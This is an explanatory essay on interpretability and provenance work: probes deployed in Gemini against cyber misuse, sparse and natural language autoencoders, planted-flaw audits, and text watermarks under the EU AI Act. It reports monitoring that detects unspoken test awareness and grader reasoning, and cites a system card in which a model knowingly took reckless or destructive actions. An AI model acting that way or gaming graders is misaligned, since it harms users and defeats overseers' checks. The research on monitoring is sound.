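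Much of the remaining work was infrastructure. The Gemini team stored activations on disk so it could try new probe designs without rerunning the main model, and it spread the long-prompt tests over many machines. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgments list 15 other people who worked on adding the probes to Gemini.

Running a probe in a live service is harder than running one in an experiment. Research tools run one experiment at a time, while a commercial system processes tokens from many users in a single batch. Its software has to send each user's activations to the right probe, keep to a time limit and handle probe failures. *Undercurrent* (2026) is a software library built to fill this gap in the existing tools.

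Because of these demands, running a probe takes more resources than its computation alone would suggest. When Alfano and colleagues ran theirs on the same chips as Beam, with 64 users at once, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five chips instead of four.

Probes also needed labelled examples. If nobody has collected examples of a kind of attack, no change in design or software can replace them. Google relied on cybersecurity experts to write and label attacks. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run improved it significantly. The probe for Beam was still improving at a million labelled passages.

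### Nine years, or about one

In a paper submitted on 16 January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that probes were already running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes therefore reached production at most nine years and three months after Alain and Bengio demonstrated them. For most of that time there was no widely used chatbot to monitor. Probes reached production at most about a year after the 2025 experiments on detecting misuse, though Google may have begun its own work before those experiments appeared.

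The paper reports error rates for prepared test sets, some of which include real traffic with personal details removed. It does not report error rates for the probes in service or identify which design Google deployed. In July 2026, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its test covered several fields, so the result does not show that the cyber probes failed. Dependable use of probes is "not shown", at least ten years and two months after the 2016 paper.

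## Was interpretability mainly an engineering problem after 2023?

A probe detects only what its developers thought to look for and could find examples of. Interpretability researchers aim more broadly to work out what a model is computing, including things nobody expected. In October 2023 Anthropic announced a result that seemed to bring that goal much closer, and wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

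Anthropic said it felt that engineering was the next obstacle, and did not claim it was the last. Later work still provides a test. If Anthropic was right, applying the same method to larger models, with more computing power and better software, should have brought researchers much closer to its goal of monitoring and steering models from the inside.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

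Most neurons in a network don't stand for a single concept, which makes models harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with its own combination of neurons. This works because any one passage involves only a few concepts, so the combinations rarely interfere.

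Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but individual neurons still responded to multiple concepts. They explain why with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's word perfectly but assigns equal probability to three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two concepts, the model always assigns equal probability to two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two concepts, even though it is harder to interpret.

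### A dictionary for activations

The team then left the language model alone and trained a second network to translate its activations. This second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, later used, the rewritten activations are

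*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, with *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ*·*x* + *cᵢ*).

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, and *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, a list of the same length. The strength *fᵢ* measures how active the feature is and is zero for most features. Training sets the directions *dᵢ*, the weights *wᵢ* and the constants *b* and *cᵢ* to minimise

loss = E[ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖ ],

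where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers and E is the average over the training tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature at a price set by λ.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *b* is zero, λ is 1 and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reconstruct *x* exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a loss of 7. The third can reconstruct it alone with a strength of 5, for a loss of 5, so training pushes the autoencoder towards using the third feature alone. Reducing that strength to 4.5 introduces an error of 0.25 but lowers the total loss to 4.75. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate how active a feature is, a fault called shrinkage.

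### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on eight billion sets of activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

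One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature. Researchers outside Anthropic had meanwhile arrived at the same method, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also applied it to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

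These were good reasons for optimism, but the 2023 paper also reported an unsolved scientific problem. In most machine learning, a falling error on test data shows that a method is improving. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory equivalent for dictionaries, so they relied on several partial signs, including their own reading of the features. They also warned that features in a one-layer model affect its output almost directly, which made it less certain that the results would carry over to deeper models.

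### Scaling up in under eight months

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others concerned deception, security flaws in code and dangerous weapons. The team cautioned that finding a feature for lying shows only that the model has a concept of lying.

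The features also affected what the model did. One was active on code that added numbers. When the researchers set it to a high value, Claude treated a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as addition and gave the answer as 3.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* explains that much of the work behind this was engineering. An autoencoder needs its training data in random order, or it learns accidental patterns from the sequence. By the time of the 2023 paper, there were 100 terabytes of data. Each computing job had to read all of it to produce its share of the shuffled data, which eventually took days.

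The team solved the problem by having each job shuffle only part of the data and distribute it among many files, which other jobs then shuffled separately. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes and distributes it among 100 files, each extra round lets the system handle 100 times as much data. Three rounds are enough for a petabyte, ten times what the team had. Finding good example texts for millions of features required another purpose-built system. The interpretability team had 18 members at the time and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers.

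Progress also followed the pattern one would expect of an engineering problem. As Templeton and colleagues used more computing power, the loss fell along a predictable curve.

### What 34 million features left out

The team's three dictionaries were incomplete, even those with a lower loss. Each left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Many features in the larger dictionaries were also "dead", meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

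| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows a problem called feature splitting. A larger dictionary divides one concept into several narrower ones, so the list of concepts that researchers find in a model depends partly on the dictionary size they chose. They can't tell from the loss which list is right.

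The largest dictionary was missing other concepts. Claude could name every London borough, and streets in many of them, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that rare concepts need large dictionaries. To include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features.

If the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features, the computing required grows roughly with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take nearly 7,000 times as much computing. The researchers thought that finding every feature would take far more computing than training Claude had, and that the field needed much more efficient algorithms. They listed this among the problems that called for new research, along with concepts that a model spreads over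 several layers.

A later experiment suggests that the share of variation a sparse autoencoder explains is a poor guide to whether it has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which those features were known. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but their true features are unknown.

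### Comparisons with simpler tools

Researchers can test whether a dictionary helps with a practical task even without an answer key. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used probing as the test. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Some classifiers used the activations directly, while others used 16 or 128 features from a sparse autoencoder.

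The team expected features to help most in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, mislabelled up to half of the examples, or tested on a different kind of text from the training data.

Much of the study tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the available methods improved results for a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no average improvement with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the kind of text changed.

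Reading the features sometimes showed what had gone wrong. For example, a classifier for the phrase "living room" used one feature that responded to equipment for scientific experiments. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers were misled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a simpler method.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful requests on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new examples, with an AUC of 0.999. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. The team had expected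 the combination to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The autoencoder's unexplained error was part of the problem. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by about 0.001 on the training examples and by 0.048 on the new ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered for recognising unfamiliar attacks. Further training on chat data reduced the drop on new examples only to 0.039.

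Features helped the team find a fault in its data. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting questions.

Changing a model's behaviour through its features also has drawbacks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that strengthening features linked to refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on many ordinary tests, even when the input was safe.

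### Was detecting harmful requests a fair test?

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. They no longer expected the tools to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too heavily in them, though they did not call them useless. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, said the team based the decision on several failed applications and a growing list of technical faults, not just the probing result.

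Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probing experiment was a poor test of dictionaries. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Smith and colleagues accepted a related point, that people's idea of harmful intent may not match any simple combination of a model's concepts.

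Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody can collect the examples a probe needs. A model that gives its own best answer and one that gives the answer its listener expects may behave identically on all available data. Telling them apart would then require some access to how each model produces its answers. On this view, rough tools can already be valuable. But Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to lower their expectations.

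The objection weakens the case against sparse autoencoders more than it supports the 2023 statement. Researchers still disagreed about what a good dictionary should be able to do, and better software could not settle that disagreement.

### Tracing steps and finding planted flaws

Some of the most encouraging work concerns how features affect one another. In an early example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that mattered most for the answer, Sacramento, stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers. Several were far from the most active, and the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity. The researchers admitted that they had picked a somewhat favourable example.

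By 2025 Anthropic was tracing such chains, called circuits, in more detail. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Other circuits showed Claude preparing a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

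Circuits can also be hard to confirm. Researchers usually test a component by switching it off, but a component may matter even if removing it changes little. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes cases in which other parts of the model took over the function of the component that was switched off.

Anthropic tested the practical value of its tools with an auditing game. One team trained a flaw into a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability. The game is a better test than a striking example because the organisers know the right answer. However, Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the teams' success was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared.

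### Descriptions in place of dictionaries

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. It uses two networks made from copies of the model under study:

1. The first network receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
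2. The second network reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the first network for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, and adjusts the second to rebuild more accurately.

Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the team first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude and added a KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, to keep the language natural. The networks explained 30–40% of the variation after this first stage and 60–80% after full training.

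The descriptions often get details wrong. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions reflected what the model would do. While Claude was writing a couplet about a carrot, a description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

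The method helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

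Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to a model with a planted flaw. Automated investigators that had the descriptions found the cause more effectively than those using other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. This partly answers the concern about the earlier game, where searching the training data had worked well.

These gains came from a new method rather than a larger dictionary. One of the method's lead developers, Kantamneni, had led the 2025 study that found no overall benefit from sparse autoencoders.

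### What the tools add to release audits

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders in its assessment of Opus 4.6. The researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant features, but a later Anthropic research note still describes studying whole conversations with such features as "unwieldy". The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300 active features per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token conversation could produce 300,000 readings, many of them about grammar or word choice.

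Natural language autoencoders are easier to read, and researchers can use them to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports such signs on 26% of problems in a standard programming test and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them. There is no independent record of what a model has recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the method indirectly by rewriting tests to look more realistic. The signs then became less common, as expected if the method worked.

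In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, the descriptions revealed unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Behaviour alone might not have distinguished a knowing transgression from a misunderstanding, and the two problems may need different remedies.

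In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The incidents show that audits with these tools had left open important questions about the models' behaviour, although the incidents do not measure how well interpretability works.

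### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team changed direction because of its negative results. In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues contrasted the ambitious search for a model's true concepts with a pragmatic approach, which accepts an imperfect tool if it helps with a real task. They planned to study how training changes a model, how deliberately deceptive models work, and how models reason at length. In December 2025 the team adopted the pragmatic approach as its general direction. By January 2026, probes were running in Gemini. They are the simpler kind of tool that had outperformed the team's autoencoders.

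Potts (2025) defended the field against several common criticisms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and pointed out that biologists have not given up. Potts also credited careful analysis of models with practical improvements, such as better ways to represent word order in long texts.

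On safety, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. No interpretability tool was publicly known to have given warning of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 or helped to fix it. Potts could not name a safety success for interpretability, and favoured relying on adversarial testing in the near term while investing seriously in interpretability for the long term.

The Opus 4.6 audit was a modest example of what Potts had found missing. An interpretability tool helped researchers trace a fault to its cause before release, although they had first noticed the fault from the model's behaviour.

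### Amodei's target for 2027

In the 2025 essay, Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, would arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The MRI may be a higher standard than the 2027 goal, but the essay does not explain how much the two differ.

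As of December 2026, Anthropic has not shown that it has met the goal. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, less than a month remains. To show success, Anthropic would need to measure how often its tools miss problems, across many kinds of problem and several models. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws in a model, but a tool that finds planted flaws may still miss those that arise naturally. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to check the results against.

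### Which parts of the 2023 statement held

Anthropic was right that the immediate obstacle was engineering. Its method worked on a commercial model within eight months, which required large data systems, more computing power and more engineers. Engineering remained important afterwards because audits have to process long conversations and natural language autoencoders need extra copies of a large model.

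The statement was too optimistic as a forecast for the following three years. The 2023 paper already lacked a good measure of success, and scaling did not show whether a dictionary had found the right concepts, how to recover the missing ones at a reasonable cost, or when features would be more useful than a simple probe. These were scientific questions, and some of the clearest progress in 2026 came from changing the method.

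Sparse autoencoders went from the October 2023 demonstration to a pre-release audit in at most two and a half years. An audit is not production use, because the tool does not run in the product. Dependable use has not been shown, so the lag from demonstration to dependable use is at least three years and two months.

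## Why did text watermarks take about four years to reach the main chatbots?

Sparse autoencoders left researchers with unsolved scientific questions, but text watermarks have a simpler theory and worked early. Researchers published a tested method in January 2023, and OpenAI had a system ready for ChatGPT about six months later, but it released no text watermark until October 2026. OpenAI spent most of that time deciding whether to use one. The technique's weaknesses made the decision harder, and European law eventually forced the company to decide.

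### How a key replaces chance

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random, favouring the more probable words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which. A watermark instead calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The number still looks random, but anyone with the key can recalculate it later and check whether the text follows the pattern.

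Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed an elegant version in November 2022. The key gives each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model writes the word with the largest value of

*r*^(1/*p*),

where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey".

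Over many sentences, "overcast" is still chosen exactly 60% of the time. This is because −(ln *r*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time for a random event with rate *p*, and the word with the shortest wait is chosen. An event with a rate of 0.6 happens before one with a rate of 0.4 in 60% of cases.

The detector recalculates the random number *r* for each word in a text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). In text written without the key, each word adds 1 on average. If the model was choosing between two equally likely words, the chosen word adds 1.5 on average, because the model picked the one with the larger *r*. Over a few hundred words, the difference becomes hard to explain by chance.

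### Counting green words

In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, described a different method. For each new token, the system uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then adds a bonus, δ, to the scores of the green tokens before the model picks one, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and both started at 50%, a bonus of 2 raises "overcast" to 88%.

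Someone writing without the key will use green tokens about half the time. To test a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. For 200 tokens with 130 green, *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce that many green tokens about once in 70,000 texts.

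This calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats any chance result in it, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, so a developer who wants a stronger signal has to accept worse writing. Aaronson's method avoids that trade-off because it changes only the source of the randomness.

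### A tournament for each word

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024, also preserves the probabilities on average. In a small version, the model draws four candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The key assigns every word a separate 0 or 1 for each of two rounds. The candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher number wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The winner of the second round goes into the text.

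When two different words are compared, the winner has a 1 about three-quarters of the time. The detector recalculates the numbers for the words in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The published system runs many more rounds. Google has released the code for other developers to use.

Google DeepMind also tested the method by watermarking some of Gemini's answers to real users. It found no statistically significant change in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic's watermarking plans led to complaints that watermarks make AI writing worse. Experts rejected that claim, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

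### Why short, exact or edited text is hard to check

A watermark needs text in which the model has several plausible choices for the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9% and it happens to be red, a green-list bonus of 2 for every alternative lowers the probability only to 99.3%. The model will almost always write "Mathematica" with or without the watermark, so the word doesn't help the detector identify watermarked text. Much computer code is similarly predictable, although comments leave more freedom.

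Short texts have the same problem. If 65% of a text's tokens are green, as in the example above, *z* is 0.3√*T*, which is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% requires a *z* of about 2.3, so a typical 50-token passage falls just short. In a 200-token passage where three-quarters of the words are forced, *z* averages only 1.1, and about one in seven unmarked texts would score at least that high.

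Changing one word also spoils the test for the next few, because the key's numbers depend on the preceding words. Suppose the key uses the four preceding words and an editor changes a quarter of all words at random. A word keeps its mark only if it and the four before it are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so a passage that would have scored 4.2 scores about 1.0.

### OpenAI's system waits three years

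In August 2024, The Verge, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over whether to release them (*OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*).

Some of the reasons were commercial. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT's users that month, 69% thought the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Willison (2024), who quoted these figures from the Wall Street Journal, concluded that a company that added a watermark would lose customers and achieve little, because several companies offered good models and a determined cheat could use an unmarked one.

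OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been*, it said the method was trivial for bad actors to get around. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.

These objections were serious, and later results support them. But they did not stop Google, which had a text watermark running in Gemini by October 2024. A few months before the European rules took effect, the blogger mvidmar found that Google was still the only company with a text watermark in production.

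| Product | First watermarked text for users | Lag from Aaronson's proposal (November 2022) | Lag from the green-list paper (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | by October 2024 | at most 23 months | at most 21 months |
| Claude | models launched after 14 August 2026 | at least 3 years 8 months | at least 3 years 6 months |
| OpenAI's models, for developers who opt in | 5 October 2026 | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 8 months |
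| ChatGPT, in the EU | in the weeks after 5 October 2026 | at least 3 years 10 months | at least 3 years 8 months |

The green-list paper is the better starting point for measuring the lag because it reports test results on a real model. OpenAI's system was ready but unreleased for about three years, which is most of the lag from either starting date.

### The law that changed the calculation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and to make them detectable as artificial. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that help with standard editing or that leave the meaning of the user's material substantially unchanged.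 A large company that breaks the rule risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act lets providers choose among watermarks, signed metadata, logs of what a model has written and other techniques, as Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* explains. A code of practice gives more specific guidance, and its second draft acknowledged that no single technique is enough. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories. Google signed on 24 July 2026, although Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people.

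This law removed much of the commercial risk that had worried OpenAI. If every provider serving Europe has to mark its text, a European user who dislikes watermarks gains little by switching from one large chatbot to another. The risk remains elsewhere, which is consistent with how OpenAI released its watermark. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, add the watermark by default only for users in the EU, while developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models. OpenAI itself says that starting in one region gives it room to learn. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

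An amending law gave systems on the EU market before 2 August four more months to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Most existing chatbots were in this group.

### What happened by 2 December 2026

Anthropic's list of supported models shows the deadline having an effect. Around early November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still listed four older models as having no text watermark. In the latest version, all 19 listed models have one. Six of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks among candidate words. This is expected, because the key can't affect the choice of word when a model always picks the most probable one.

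OpenAI's progress is less clear. On 6 November Timewell (2026) still described ChatGPT's watermark as rolling out, with the EU first.

The extra four months ended on 2 December as planned. Poland's enforcement office, the first national one in the EU to be fully set up, had been running since 28 October. But common technical standards for marking and detection were still being prepared, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

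The public also had few ways to check text for watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to some business customers. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), published on the day of the deadline, quotes Aaronson as saying he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

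### How often a flag is right

OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. Its announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes text watermarks and their detectors as "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's test results, reported in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, support that description. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

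OpenAI also reported that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

How often a detector's flags are right depends on the base rate, the share of texts that carry the watermark. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each. If 100 are marked, the detector flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 are marked, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so under half of its flags are right.

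| Text checked | Share of marked texts found | Flags that are right if 100 in 1,000 are marked | Flags that are right if 10 in 1,000 are marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 80% | 90% | 45% |
| 400 tokens | 95% | 91% | 49% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 65% | 15% |

When marked texts are rare, testing longer passages barely makes a flag more reliable, because the detector still wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. A stricter threshold helps more, but it misses more marked texts. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for marked and unmarked text, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower detection at 200 tokens from 80% to about 53%. With 10 marked texts in 1,000, about 84% of flags would be correct.

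Each company also has its own key, so anyone checking whether a major chatbot wrote a text has to run several detectors. If three independent detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked text has about a 3% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. In the case with 10 marked texts, only about one flag in five would be correct.

Even a correct detection can mislead, because a watermark shows only that a model probably chose some of the words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press release that a person drafted and Claude then translated or cleaned up. A translation carries a full watermark, since Claude chose every word. Light proofreading usually adds too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but heavier editing may add enough. The Next Web (2026) points out that the Act exempts standard editing,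 such as fixing grammar, and that such editing leaves little detectable watermark. A flag on a translated or heavily edited text is not a false positive as OpenAI and Anthropic use the term, but the writer might well feel wrongly accused.

OpenAI's figures come from prepared tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published error rates for texts that people submit for checking, or promised to keep those rates within a stated limit. Dependable use of text watermarks is therefore "not shown", at least three years and ten months after the green-list paper.

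### Why images were easier

An image has much more room for a watermark than text does. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel colour image contains three million numbers, and a system can change each one slightly without anyone noticing. Small changes to many pixels add up, as they do in adversarial examples, and here the developer uses them to carry a signal. A 200-token answer has only 200 choices, and the subject determines many of them.

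Text can also carry a hidden signal in unusual spaces or look-alike characters. Goedecke points out that such a pattern would take less work to add than SynthID and be just as easy to detect. But retyping the passage removes it, because the pattern is separate from the wording. Anthropic says its watermark uses no hidden characters.

OpenAI moved faster with images than with text. It began attaching signed metadata to its images in 2024, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. In May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark, which survives such changes better, and opened a public tool for checking images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that it extended the watermark and the tool to audio at the end of July, more than two months before it announced its text watermark.

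Google launched a separate public detector on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026) describes it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its partners.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested the public tools that 13 companies offered for images and video and concluded that they also needed work. Images and video have more room for a signal than text does, but that does not ensure that a company builds a good detector or that different companies' tools work together.

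### Was OpenAI right to wait?

OpenAI's fear of false accusations was well founded. A teacher who punished every student flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate would sometimes be wrong more often than right. Students writing in a second language may be especially at risk, since they have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate or rephrase their own ideas. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that such watermarks will flag some text they shouldn't and miss some they should, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Mike Masnick likens the marks to a badge of public shame in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026).

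Willison's argument about determined cheats is also sound, and the law only partly addresses it. People can still run open-weight models without a watermark, or rewrite a marked model's output. Watermarks work better for catching people who copy and paste without thinking about detection, as many people probably do.

But most of these objections are to how people might use a detector, and a company can add a watermark without giving everyone a detector. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. OpenAI could have done it in 2023 and spent three years learning how well its watermark survived ordinary use. It might have lost some customers, though the survey figure of nearly 30% is weak evidence of how many, since people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. Masnick notes that many people were upset by Anthropic's announcement even though Google already appeared to be doing something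 similar with Gemini.

Watermarks also have an advantage over the AI detectors that publishers and schools can already buy. Detectors such as Pangram have no key and look for habits of style, which some human writers share. The numbers from a watermark's key are unrelated to how a person writes, so a developer can calculate how often unmarked text will be flagged by chance and set the threshold accordingly.

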